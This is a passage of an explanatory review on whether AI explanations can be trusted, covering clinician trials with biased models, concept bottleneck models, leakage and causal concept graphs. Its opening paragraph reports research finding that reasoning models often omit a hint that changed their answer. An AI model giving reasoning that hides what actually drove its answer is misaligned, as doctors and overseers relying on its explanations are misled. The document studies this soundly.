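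To test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers can add a known influence to the prompt. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The test can show that a known cause is missing from the text, but it cannot confirm that the reasons given are the real ones.

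In a medical example, Asadi and colleagues collected descriptions that models gave of missing images. The descriptions included signs of disease, and a doctor who assumed the model had based its answer on those signs would have been mistaken.

### Trials with clinicians

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if its readers can act on it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023 and described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the experiment, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each judged two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions, three from a standard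 model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half also saw heatmaps.

One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The researchers produced its heatmaps with a network trained to predict age, so the heatmaps highlighted bones outside the lungs. An attentive reader could in principle have noticed the fault.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the benefit of heatmaps under the biased models ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a modest benefit is possible, but the heatmaps were far from a reliable safeguard against biased models.

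Newer work has mostly found similar results. The review of 51 studies found that explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for instance by including cases the model had got wrong, and only two of those found an improvement. In one of the more rigorous studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 per cent accuracy unaided, 87.7 per cent with the model's predictions, and 88.5 per cent with both predictions and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant, and 31 per cent of the decisions that changed because of the explanations changed for the worse. The review also describes a larger experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong advice. Its designers drew the heatmaps by hand, so poor attribution methods cannot explain this result.

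More specific explanations may simply make people accept a system's output faster. In *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI*, Prinster and Mahmood (2024) compared local explanations of a particular X-ray with global explanations of how the system works in general, in a study of 220 physicians. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*, local explanations led participants to trust the diagnosis more quickly, whether or not it was correct.

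Results for written explanations are less consistent. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with text, a heatmap, both or neither. Text alone led to over-reliance, while text and heatmap together were the most useful. Explanations did harm when the prediction was correct but the explanation was wrong, or the reverse. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, radiologists followed wrong advice most often when the model listed several possible diagnoses, and correct advice most often when it wrote out its steps. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, a study in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 found that explanations by language models raised confidence even when the model was wrong, and that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. Reliance also increased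 when people saw the explanation before forming their own view.

Written steps helped in the radiology experiment, but that doesn't show they were faithful. A radiologist who reads "fluid at the base of the left lung" can check the scan. If she finds no fluid, she has a reason to doubt the diagnosis, whatever caused the model to give it. Finding fluid tells her something about the patient, but not whether the model's answer depended on it.

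## Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts from the input that a doctor can name and check, such as "bone spur" or "joint space narrowing", and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. Researchers had built systems of this kind for recognising faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) returned to the idea with deep networks and studied what happens when an expert corrects a concept that the model got wrong.

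### From image to concepts to grade

An encoder g turns the input x into a score for each concept, and a decoder f turns the scores into an answer, so the prediction is f(g(x)). In terms of probabilities,

P(Y, C | X) = P(Y | C) · P(C | X).

The encoder computes P(C | X) and the decoder computes P(Y | C). The decoder does not receive the image X, so once the concepts C are fixed, nothing else in the image can affect the answer Y. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice et al., 2026) makes this one of three requirements for an interpretable model. The other two are that the model and its user agree on what each concept means, and that the user can follow the rule that combines the concepts.

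Suppose a model grades arthritis in a knee X-ray from 0 to 3, using three concepts that also run from 0 to 3. Its decoder, with weights invented here, is

grade = 0.5 × narrowing + 0.3 × bone spurs + 0.2 × bone hardening.

For one X-ray the encoder gives scores of 1, 3 and 1, so the grade is 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.6. A radiologist sees that the apparent bone spur is an image artefact, so she changes the spur score from 3 to 0 and leaves the others alone. The grade falls to 0.7. Her change is the intervention do(spurs = 0) on the model, and she could have worked out its effect on paper.

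A concept can be worth correcting even if it does not cause the disease. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might predict arthritis without causing it.

To build such a model, a developer needs training examples with labels for the concepts as well as the answers. She can take an existing network, resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and penalise each unit for departing from its label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

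- Independent training fits the decoder to the true concept labels.
- Sequential training fits the decoder to the predictions of an encoder that has already finished training.
- Joint training fits both parts at once, minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts.

If λ is small, joint training can improve the answer by letting the concept scores drift away from their stated meanings.

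### The original results

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays and ten concepts that radiologists use in grading them. The bottleneck models predicted grades from 0 to 3 with a typical error (root mean square) of 0.418 after sequential or joint training and 0.435 after independent training, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. Using the concepts therefore did not reduce accuracy on this task. It did reduce accuracy in identifying 200 species of bird, where the ordinary network misclassified 17.5 per cent of photographs and the bottleneck models misclassified 19.9 to 24.3 per cent.

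Replacing two concept scores with their recorded values reduced the error on knees from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model gave the best results when all ten were replaced, presumably because its decoder had learned from true values. In a joint model with λ = 0.01, replacing scores slightly increased the error.

The corrections in this experiment came from a program that looked up values in the dataset, not from a radiologist. Koh and colleagues say that showing a benefit from real collaboration would need careful human studies. Radiologists had assessed bone spurs and hardening only in people who had arthritis in at least one knee at some visit, and the researchers set these concepts to 0 for everyone else. Some of the zeros therefore reflect a grade that a radiologist had already given, which may have made the corrections look more useful than a fresh reading would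 be.

Another experiment tested whether concepts make a model less reliant on shortcuts. The researchers pasted each species of bird onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7 per cent of the test images, and the bottleneck models misclassified 48 to 50 per cent. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so the concept is less strongly correlated with any one background than the species is.

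The protection a concept bottleneck offers depends on the concepts and the training data. If a scanner mark accompanies every lung lesion in the training images, the encoder can learn to predict "lesion" from the mark. The encoder is still a deep network, and a concept's name does not show which pixels the encoder uses to predict it.

### Medical uses and the value of a correction

*Interpretable and intervenable ultrasonography-based machine learning models for pediatric appendicitis* (Marcinkevičs, Reis Wolfertstetter and colleagues, 2024) applied the design to children with suspected appendicitis. The ultrasound-based models predict the diagnosis, its severity and how doctors should manage it. Earlier decision-support systems had mostly used laboratory results, clinical scores and CT scans, although ultrasound is non-invasive and widely available.

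*When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) studies corrections to predicted concepts in breast ultrasound. The models predict whether a lesion is malignant from six kinds of descriptor in BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for breast imaging, such as the lesion's margin and orientation. Before any correction, the AUC was 0.965 to 0.975 on images from a private collection, 0.869 to 0.885 on one public dataset and 0.714 to 0.728 on another. The models predicted the descriptors poorly, so a radiologist would often have had descriptors to correct.

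Correcting a concept score accurately can still make the final answer worse. Suppose the spur in the knee example is real but small, and the correct scores for narrowing, spurs and hardening are 2, 1 and 1, which give a grade of 1.5. The encoder's scores of 1, 3 and 1 gave 1.6 because its two errors almost cancelled out. If the radiologist corrects only the spur score, the grade falls to 1.0, which is further from the correct grade.

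Some developers have therefore trained models to reduce the harm that corrections cause. Lai and colleagues show that this goal can mislead, using the identity

loss after correction = loss before + harm − gain.

Harm is the average increase in loss from corrections that make the prediction worse, counting the rest as zero, and gain is the corresponding average decrease from corrections that make it better. Corrections reduce the average loss by 0.08 for a model with a harm of 0.02 and a gain of 0.10, but by only 0.04 for one with a harm of 0.01 and a gain of 0.05. The second model has less harm but is less useful. In the breast experiments, training on the worst possible correction instead of the average one reduced harm but reduced gain by more in all 21 comparisons. The researchers started both kinds of model from the same uncorrected prediction, so the difference came from how the models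 responded to corrections.

### Concepts as vectors

A single number per concept discards much of the image, which reduces accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. Concept embedding models, which appeared in 2022, replace each number with a vector. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, describe how they work. For each concept, the encoder computes a vector c⁺ for "present", a vector c⁻ for "absent" and a probability p that the concept is present. The decoder receives the mixture

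ĉ = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻.

If c⁺ is (2, 1), c⁻ is (0, −1) and p is 0.75, the mixture is (1.5, 0.5). An expert who confirms the concept sets p to 1, and the decoder then receives (2, 1).

The encoder recomputes both vectors for every image, so c⁺ might be (2, 1) for one knee and (2, 3) for another. The two knees could then receive different grades even if an expert had confirmed identical concepts for both. The named concepts no longer determine the grade, and the user cannot tell from them why the grades differ.

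Hill and colleagues found that these vectors contain finer distinctions than their labels. For example, the vectors for "contains vegetables" may distinguish onions from carrots. The researchers use a second network to find such patterns and turn them into new concepts, which people can interpret and correct. This reduces the need for detailed labels, but it also confirms that a vector carries more information than its concept's name suggests.

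### Concepts without clinicians

Labelling ten concepts takes roughly ten times as much work as labelling one. Many developers therefore automate the process, and De Felice and colleagues use a common version of it:

1. A language model lists concepts that are relevant to the task.
2. A filter removes names that are too long, too similar to another concept or to the answer, or absent from the training data.
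3. CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text, scores how well each image matches each concept's name, and the scores supply the labels.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such shortcuts on pictures of imaginary robots. A known rule, with some randomness, assigned each robot to one of two types according to its body parts. An ordinary network classified 88 per cent of the robots correctly. The table shows the percentage that two concept models classified correctly before and after all uncertain concepts were corrected using the dataset's ground-truth labels.

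| Source of the concepts | Bottleneck model, before / after | Embedding model, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| The rule itself | 84.5 / 92.0 | 84.2 / 89.2 |
| Human annotators who had seen only some foot shapes | 77.6 / 85.7 | 85.8 / 87.6 |
| The same list, with labels from CLIP | 71.9 / 53.6 | 84.8 / 84.8 |
| A language model | 72.7 / 64.1 | 85.3 / 85.2 |

With the right concepts and perfect corrections, the bottleneck model beat the ordinary network. When the concept list lacked some foot shapes, the bottleneck model remained about two points behind, because people can correct only the concepts on the list. The embedding model's vectors contained the missing information, but its decoder had learned from familiar foot shapes and made little use of it.

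With automatic concepts, corrections substantially reduced the bottleneck model's accuracy. They hardly affected the embedding model's accuracy, partly because the procedure selected only about 5 per cent of the robots for correction. This stability is partly reassuring, but a user who corrects the embedding model's concepts has little influence on its answer.

Experts who make mistakes also help less than perfect ones. Using the right concepts, the bottleneck model reached 88.6 per cent accuracy when a simulated expert, who was right about each concept 80 per cent of the time, corrected at most one concept per robot. Accuracy fell to 86.0 per cent when the expert corrected every uncertain concept. The expert's corrections achieved 42 per cent of the improvement from perfect corrections, while those of a language model that was also right about 80 per cent of the time achieved 11 per cent.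 The language model's errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

These are simple artificial images, so the percentages may not carry over to medicine, but such controlled comparisons are difficult with real datasets. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on concept models and found that 72 used the same collection of bird photographs, while 15 used the most popular medical dataset.

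### Leakage

Replacing a model's concept scores with correct values can reduce accuracy, because a score may carry information beyond the concept it is named for. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose 100 patients all have bone spurs, half with severe arthritis and half with mild. The presence of a spur does not distinguish the two groups, so predictions from that concept alone can be at most 50 per cent accurate. But during joint training, the encoder learns to score the spur at 0.9 in severe cases and 0.6 in mild ones. Both scores correctly indicate that a spur is present, and a decoder that predicts severe arthritis above 0.75 is right for all 100 patients.

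Now a radiologist confirms each spur by setting its score to 1. This changes none of the yes-or-no answers, but the decoder outputs severe arthritis for everyone and accuracy falls to 50 per cent. The 0.3 difference could have come from the size of the spur, which would be a reasonable basis for the grade, or from a scanner mark, in which case the "bone spur" score is carrying the shortcut through the bottleneck. The list of concepts is the same in both cases. Lai and colleagues note that some researchers defend leakage as benign, but a verifier would need to know what the extra information was before accepting that.

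Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor with access only to the true concepts:

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy from true concepts, 0).

In the example, Λ is 100 − 50, or 50 percentage points. The measure is clear but can miss leakage. If mistaken concepts lower a model's score by ten points and leakage raises it by five, the model stays below the ceiling and Λ is 0. The ceiling is also an estimate outside artificial datasets.

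Skirzyński and colleagues used a test that does not require the ceiling. They rounded each model's concept scores to 0 or 1 and fed the rounded scores back to the model as corrections. The models trained on automatic concepts lost about as much accuracy as they had when corrected with the ground-truth labels, even though rounding had not changed any yes-or-no answer. This is strong evidence that these models relied on the exact scores. But rounding also discards real uncertainty, such as a score of 0.55 for a blurred spur, so some of the loss may not be leakage in the harmful sense. Corrections also reduced accuracy on two real datasets.

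Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- **Yes-or-no concepts.** If the decoder receives only 0 or 1, the scores 0.6 and 0.9 become identical. In the example, accuracy falls to 50 per cent, which is all the concept can support.
- **Independent training.** A decoder that has seen only true labels cannot learn a hidden meaning for 0.6. Kalampalikis and colleagues credit this proposal to *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021).
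- **Separate representations.** Extra terms in training discourage one concept's representation from carrying information about another.
- **Restricted connections.** In the model that Kalampalikis and colleagues propose, an expert specifies which concepts may affect which answers, and the network blocks all other paths. This prevents irrelevant concepts from carrying information. They report that it can avoid leakage, although the score of a permitted concept could in principle still have a hidden meaning.

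A developer can also give the extra information a channel separate from the concepts. Koh and colleagues warned that such a channel may also carry information about the concepts, so that correcting a concept no longer removes all of its influence. Kalampalikis and colleagues therefore limit the channel during training and measure how much it contributes. Barbiero and colleagues used a similar division between concepts and everything else to build language models that matched opaque ones, and they conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design. They may be right about total accuracy, but if the list of concepts is incomplete, the part of the answer that comes through the extra channel remains unexplained.

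### How the concepts relate to one another

A standard bottleneck model treats its concepts as independent of one another given the input, so that

P(C | X) = P(C₁ | X) · P(C₂ | X) · … · P(Cₖ | X).

It also treats every concept as a direct cause of the answer. De Felice and colleagues object to both assumptions. They imagine a model that predicts lung cancer from the concepts "cough" and "smoker". Its graph has an arrow from each concept to the diagnosis, so a reader might conclude that suppressing a cough would lower the risk of cancer. But the cancer can cause the cough, so the arrow from "cough", like the arrow from income in the earlier heart-attack example, correctly describes the model but not the disease.

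The independence assumption leaves more of the decision process hidden. The encoder computes both concepts in shared layers and may detect "smoker" partly from features that also indicate a cough. The graph cannot show this because it has no arrow between the two concepts. If a doctor changes "smoker" to "no", the score for "cough" does not change, even if the same misread feature produced both, so she has to notice and correct the second error herself.

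She can therefore answer interventional questions about the step from concepts to diagnosis, provided the concepts leak no extra information, but not about how the model arrived at the concepts. Causal CGM and C2BM drop both assumptions by adding arrows between concepts and letting some concepts affect the answer only through others.

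## Models with an explicit causal graph of concepts

In the causal concept graph model (Causal CGM) of Dominici and colleagues, the arrows only need to show how the model reaches an answer. In the causally reliable concept bottleneck model (C2BM) of De Felice and colleagues, they should also match real causes. Both papers present the graph as a way to check a model, for instance to establish that a sensitive attribute does not influence its answer. Such a check is sound only if the arrows show every path by which information can reach the answer.

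### How a Causal CGM computes an answer

Suppose a model reads knee X-rays and has three concepts: joint space narrowing, bone spurs and severe arthritis. A Causal CGM treats its answer, severe arthritis, as one more concept. Nobody tells the model which concepts depend on which, so at the start of training it must allow an arrow from every concept to every other. Computing narrowing would then require spurs, and computing spurs would require narrowing. The model avoids this loop by predicting each concept twice:

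1. An encoder turns the image x into a latent factor uᵢ for each concept. As in a concept embedding model, this consists of two vectors, cᵢ⁺ for "present" and cᵢ⁻ for "absent".
2. A small classifier reads uᵢ and makes a first estimate, v′ᵢ, of the probability that the concept is present.
3. The model mixes the two vectors in proportion to that estimate.
4. Another network predicts the final value vᵢ from the mixtures for all the other concepts, after multiplying each by the strength of its arrow into concept i.

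First estimates feed into final values and never the reverse, so the computation has a starting point even when arrows run both ways between two concepts.

The arrow strengths form a table A, called an adjacency matrix, with a row and a column for each concept. Their starting values depend on how uncertain one concept remains once another is known, which can differ between the two directions. Training then adjusts them. It sets any strength below a threshold to zero, which keeps the graph sparse, and it penalises loops with the term

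L(A) = trace[(I + (β/k) A∘A)ᵏ] − k.

Here k is the number of concepts, I is the identity matrix, β is a positive constant, A∘A squares each strength separately, and the trace is the sum of the diagonal. For two concepts with arrows of strength a and b in opposite directions, and β = 1, the penalty is a²b²/2. If both strengths are 0.8, the penalty is about 0.20, and deleting either arrow reduces it to zero. The penalty is symmetric in a and b, so which arrow remains depends on the starting values and on which arrow helps more to predict the labels.

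The full training loss adds this penalty to two prediction errors. The first is the error of the initial estimates. The second is the error of the final values when the model receives the true labels of the other concepts instead of its own estimates. Using the true labels limits leakage and prepares the model for later interventions.

At test time, the model unfolds the graph, starting with the concepts that have no incoming arrows, which keep the values the classifier predicts from the image. It then computes their children, then the children's children, until it reaches the answer. Dominici and colleagues prove that training on a single step is enough, because both copies of a concept represent the same thing and a child's probability given its parents is the same whichever copy supplies them. On an artificial benchmark, training with one, two or three steps gave accuracies of 85.0, 83.8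 and 85.0 per cent. If weak loops remain after training, the program deletes their weakest arrows.

### Interventions, counterfactuals and blocking

To carry out do(spurs = 1), the program fixes "spurs" at 1 and sets the strength of every arrow into it to zero. This can change the concepts that depend on spurs, but not the concepts that spurs depend on. A radiologist's correction works the same way, so correcting one concept can also correct those that depend on it. In an ordinary bottleneck model, correcting a concept can fix the model's answer but not its other concepts.

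The model computes counterfactuals in Pearl's three steps, using the latent factors that its encoder computes from the image as the outside factors. In one example from the paper, a model had classified a face photograph as smiling, not attractive and without lipstick. Applying do(lipstick = 1) changed the labels for "attractive" and "heavy makeup" to yes.

The graph also allows two checks before anyone uses the model. An inspector can first look for a chain of arrows from one concept to another. If there is none, changing the first concept cannot affect the second. If there is one, she can test whether she can cut it, which Dominici and colleagues call blocking. She fixes every child of the concept she is worried about, then changes that concept and sees whether the model's answer changes.

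A chain with invented numbers shows what happens. Let A → B → C, with

- B = 0.8A
- C = 0.5B

In the chain, raising A by 1 raises B by 0.8 and C by 0.4, but it has no effect on C once the inspector fixes B. A flat model reads A and B separately from the image and computes C = 0.3A + 0.5B, so raising A by 1 raises C by 0.3 whether or not she fixes B.

If A is gender, B is income and C is a risk score, blocking removes gender's influence on the score through income. It also replaces the model's own estimate of income with a fixed value, which somebody has to supply. In the experiments, this value came from the dataset's labels. A hospital without such labels would have to delete the arrow from gender to income instead, which a readable graph makes possible.

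### Results on four datasets

Dominici and colleagues tested the model on four datasets, none of them medical: Checkmark, an artificial dataset of three numbers; dSprites, which contains simple coloured shapes; CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities; and CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs for which software generated the concepts. The table shows the average percentage of labels, including both the concepts and the answer, that each model predicted correctly.

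| Model | Checkmark | dSprites | CelebA | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque network | 90.15 | 99.53 | 79.55 | 94.85 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 90.34 | 99.55 | 79.00 | 92.17 |
| Concept embedding model | 89.09 | 99.48 | 79.17 | 92.04 |
| Causal CGM, learnt graph | 88.24 | 99.44 | 78.23 | 93.32 |

The paper describes this as matching the opaque network and gives "within one percentage point" as an example of competitive performance. The Causal CGM meets that standard only on dSprites and trails by 1.3 to 1.9 points on the other three datasets. Losing one or two points may well be acceptable if users can check the model.

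Correcting some concepts improved a Causal CGM's other predictions more than it did in models that don't link concepts in a graph. The researchers first disturbed the inputs so that the models made more mistakes, then replaced predicted concepts with their true labels. On CelebA, seven corrections raised accuracy on the uncorrected labels by about 15 percentage points. Bottleneck and embedding models gained a similar amount only after every concept was corrected. For the answer alone, a Causal CGM needed three or four corrections, while the other models needed ten or eleven. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary bottleneck model did better than the Causal CGM once every concept was correct, which the paper attributes partly to how the researchers had disturbed the inputs.

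In the blocking test, 0 per cent of a concept's effect remained after blocking in the Causal CGM on all four datasets. About 98 to 100 per cent remained in bottleneck models, and 100 to 106 per cent in embedding models. The underlying effects, in percentage points, are more informative than these percentages.

| Dataset | Bottleneck model, before / after | Embedding model, before / after | Causal CGM, before / after |
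|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmark | 28.36 / 27.79 | 11.59 / 11.89 | 16.15 / 0 |
| dSprites | 0.64 / 0.64 | 2.43 / 2.43 | 34.13 / 0 |
| CelebA | 5.58 / 5.46 | 1.00 / 1.06 | 0.04 / 0 |

On CelebA the Causal CGM had almost no effect to remove, and the embedding model's 106 per cent is a rise from 1.00 to 1.06, well within the margin of error. The dSprites result is more substantial, since an effect of 34 points disappeared. But the results for both models could be predicted from the chain example, so the experiment confirms that the program works as designed. A flat model has no arrows between concepts, so fixing other concepts can hardly change the effect of the one under test.

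Training also included a small reward for concepts that have large effects on others, so the model was partly trained to respond to interventions. On dSprites, this reward raised the average effect between concepts from 6.9 to 17.5 points. On CelebA, it helped when the researchers supplied the graph, but when the graph was learnt, the average effect fell from 2.9 to 2.2.

### Reading the learnt graphs

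A readable graph can let an inspector see faults without running a stress test. For example, from one model that predicts a person's sex in CelebA, the researchers extracted the rule that a person is male if the model finds neither lipstick nor heavy makeup.

The graphs are not unique, however. Dominici and colleagues trained a second version of the model with a fixed graph, which a causal discovery algorithm had found in the labels. The arrow runs from "attractive" to "lipstick" in the version that learnt its own graph, and the opposite way in the fixed-graph version. The two versions therefore answer "what if this person wore lipstick?" differently, because only the fixed-graph version can change "attractive" in response. The example about the smiling face agrees with the fixed-graph version.

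The paper acknowledges that retraining on the same data can produce a different graph. It replies that there is no correct graph to recover, because a model's decision process, unlike a disease, has no single true causal structure. Users can compare several trained models and choose the one with the most acceptable graph, which they could not do with opaque networks. This is a good answer as long as each graph accurately describes its own model.

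### C2BM's graph of real causes

De Felice and colleagues object that a Causal CGM captures only associations, because it learns its arrows from the same data as the rest of the model. A C2BM instead receives its graph before training, either from experts or from software that builds it in two stages.

The software begins with Greedy Equivalence Search, a causal discovery algorithm. The algorithm starts with no arrows, repeatedly adds whichever one most improves the fit to the data, and then removes any whose removal improves the fit. Where the data fit equally well with an arrow in either direction, it leaves the link undirected. A language model then chooses one of three answers for each undirected link: changing the first variable changes the second, changing the second changes the first, or neither. The software retrieves web pages and abstracts of scientific papers and adds the five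 most relevant passages to the prompt. It runs the prompt ten times and uses the most frequent answer.

The researchers tested this on 10,000 artificial records from each of five networks whose true graphs are known. The errors counted in the table are arrows that are missing, extra, reversed or undirected, so a graph can have more errors than the true graph has arrows.

| Network | True arrows | Errors in a flat graph | Errors after discovery | Errors after the language model |
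|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs (proteins in cells) | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance (car insurance) | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder (hail forecasting) | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 |

A separate score in the paper shows what the apparently large improvement on Sachs consists of. The score adds 1/5 for each true arrow left undirected and more for any other mistake. Before the language model was applied, the score was 3.4, or 17 × 1/5, so the algorithm had found all 17 links but none of their directions. Afterwards it was 1.83, which corresponds to one reversed arrow (1/3) and six real links that the language model had deleted (6 × 1/4). A doctor using such a graph would wrongly conclude that six direct effects between proteins did not exist.

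For the Sachs network, the researchers supplied documents by hand because the information was hard to find online, and they mention the original Sachs paper as an example. With the retrieved text, 7 errors remained, compared with 12 without it. If the passages came from the paper that reported the network, the test shows that a language model can extract a known graph from a description of it. That is useful for well-studied diseases, but it gives little evidence that a model can identify mechanisms nobody has described.

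The language model also cannot restore a link that the algorithm missed, or review one that already has a direction, so it made no difference on Hailfinder. It did badly without the algorithm, making 20 errors on Sachs and the maximum possible 351 on Insurance. The method also needs plenty of data. Errors on Hailfinder rose from 22 to 56 when it had 100 records instead of 10,000.

### Equations that change with the input

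Once it has a graph, a C2BM computes each concept as a weighted sum of its parents,

Vᵢ = Σⱼ θᵢⱼ Vⱼ.

The weights θ differ from one input to the next. An encoder turns the input into a latent vector Uᵢ for each concept, and another network, called a hypernetwork, computes that concept's weights from Uᵢ. The model then applies a function to the weighted sum to keep the result between 0 and 1. It computes concepts without parents directly from their latent vectors.

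A simple sum can represent a complicated relation if its weights change with the input. For example, the model can reproduce V₂ = e^V₁ using V₂ = θV₁, with a weight of about 2.72 when V₁ is 1 and about 3.69 when V₁ is 2. For any one patient, the user can check a short sum by hand.

A model can have a correct arrow between two concepts but give it an implausible weight. De Felice and colleagues illustrate their model with an artificial patient from the Asia network who has lung cancer. Shortness of breath has two parents in the graph, bronchitis and "either", which means lung cancer or tuberculosis. Bronchitis has a positive weight, but "either" has a stronger negative one, so the model predicts no shortness of breath. The arrow correctly runs from disease to symptom, but the negative weight means the disease makes the model less likely to predict the symptom. A user who reads the weights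 would at least notice this problem. The researchers say they claim only to approximate the results of the true equations, not to recover the equations themselves.

C2BM was about as accurate on the task as an opaque network. The one medical image dataset contains chest X-rays labelled only for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. C2BM classified 80.5 per cent correctly, compared with 80.0 per cent for the opaque network and about 77 per cent for ordinary bottleneck models. A language model had proposed the concepts, an image-text network had labelled them, and there was no true graph for comparison. The experiment shows that the design need not reduce accuracy on X-rays. It does not show that the concepts or arrows were medically correct.

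In a test closer to the scanner mark example, the model had to decide whether a coloured handwritten digit was odd or even. In the training images every odd digit was green, and in the test images every even digit was green. The discovery algorithm drew an arrow between colour and parity, and the language model removed it. The predictions still followed colour, as they did in every other model, because the encoder had learnt the shortcut. When the researchers replaced the predicted digit with the true one, C2BM's accuracy rose to about 90 per cent, a larger improvement than in any competing model.

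The graph helped by giving a person who knew the right digit more influence over the answer. But an inspector who examined it before use would have found no arrow from colour and might have concluded that the model ignored colour.

### Influences that bypass the graph

In both designs, predictions depend on the named concepts and on latent vectors that the encoder computes from the raw input. A Causal CGM predicts a child from the mixtures vⱼcⱼ⁺ + (1 − vⱼ)cⱼ⁻ of its parents, and both vectors in each mixture come from the image. Setting a parent's value vⱼ to 1 selects cⱼ⁺, which still varies from image to image. In a C2BM, the latent vector determines the weights. An attribute visible in the image can therefore affect the answer without passing through the node for that attribute.

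Adding one term to the chain example shows the effect on blocking. Let C = 0.5B + W, where W is the contribution of the latent vectors, and suppose the encoder has learnt to make W equal 0.3 when the image shows attribute A and 0 otherwise. The table gives the change in C when the inspector has fixed B.

| Change | Chain alone | Chain with latent vectors | Flat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the concept A from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
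| Edit the image so that A appears in it | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Blocking changes a node's value but not the image, so it gives a result of zero for the chain with latent vectors. However, if a patient's sex or race is visible in the scan, that information reaches the encoder as well as the node, and the model behaves like the flat one for that patient.

This objection follows from the definitions in the two papers, neither of which tests a blocked model by editing its images. The zeros in their tables are correct for interventions on concept nodes, but they don't cover changes to the image. Dominici and colleagues include the image in their formal definition, with an arrow from it to every latent factor. The graph they use for verification contains only the named concepts, so it omits the path through the image. The three outside factors in the hospital classifier were independent of one another,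 but latent factors that come from the same image are not independent unless training makes them so, as DiConStruct's training is meant to do.

De Felice and colleagues prove a theorem that makes the bypass explicit: a C2BM can approximate any function of its input, whatever its graph. Their argument for a concept with a single parent is that

Vᵢ = rᵢ(Uᵢ) × Vⱼ,

where the hypernetwork rᵢ can be any function of the image, so the product can be too. Suppose the graph for collapsed lung contains only the arrow smoker → collapsed lung, and "smoker" has the value 1. If the hypernetwork returns a weight of 4 whenever the scanner mark is present and −4 whenever it is absent, the diagnosis depends entirely on the mark. A user would see a graph in which smoking is the only cause. The theorem shows that such a network is possible, not that training will produce one.

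Several results suggest that trained models do make heavy use of the latent vectors:

- **Missing concepts.** In one version of the Asia data, the researchers left smoking as the only concept from which to predict shortness of breath. Bottleneck models were right 56 to 59 per cent of the time. C2BM scored 70.8 per cent, almost the same as the opaque network's 71.0.
- **Wrong graphs.** On Hailfinder, C2BM's accuracy was 74.0 per cent after the researchers had altered 5 per cent of the arrows at random and 72.4 after they had altered all of them. The other four networks showed equally small changes.
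- **Few concepts.** On an artificial benchmark, a Causal CGM scored 85.0 per cent with all the relevant concepts and 85.5 with only a tenth of them.

Both papers present these results as robustness, which is fair with respect to accuracy. But the results are cause for concern about verification, because a graph that can be entirely wrong without affecting the model's answers cannot do much to determine them.

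The rules for dSprites also suggest that the Causal CGM relies on information missing from its extracted rules. In this dataset, a heart on the right is large, a heart at the top is red, and the answer is positive if the shape is both large and red. The extracted rules infer shape from size, and colour from shape, and ignore position. Suppose half the shapes are hearts, positions are evenly spread, and every other shape is small and blue. Someone who followed the rules literally would be wrong about shape for a quarter of the images, about colour for a quarter and about the answer for an eighth. They would average about 90 per cent across the six labels, but the model scored 99.4. The difference presumably comes from the latent vectors. The printed rules omit the latent term for simplicity, and the paper cautions that latent information may override a rule for a particular image.

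*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the difficulty to training, which requires a concept's latent representation to contain all the information about that concept but does not prevent it from containing other information. The paper also notes that this affects interventions, since knowing that a spur is absent does not determine the representation when many vectors are compatible with "absent".

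### What the graph can still verify

The graphs are still useful despite the bypass. A doctor who overrides "smoker" can see from the arrows which other concepts may change as a result. She can also correct a mistake near the start of the chain and let the correction spread. Both uses involve interventions on concept nodes, and the model properly computes how these affect other concepts.

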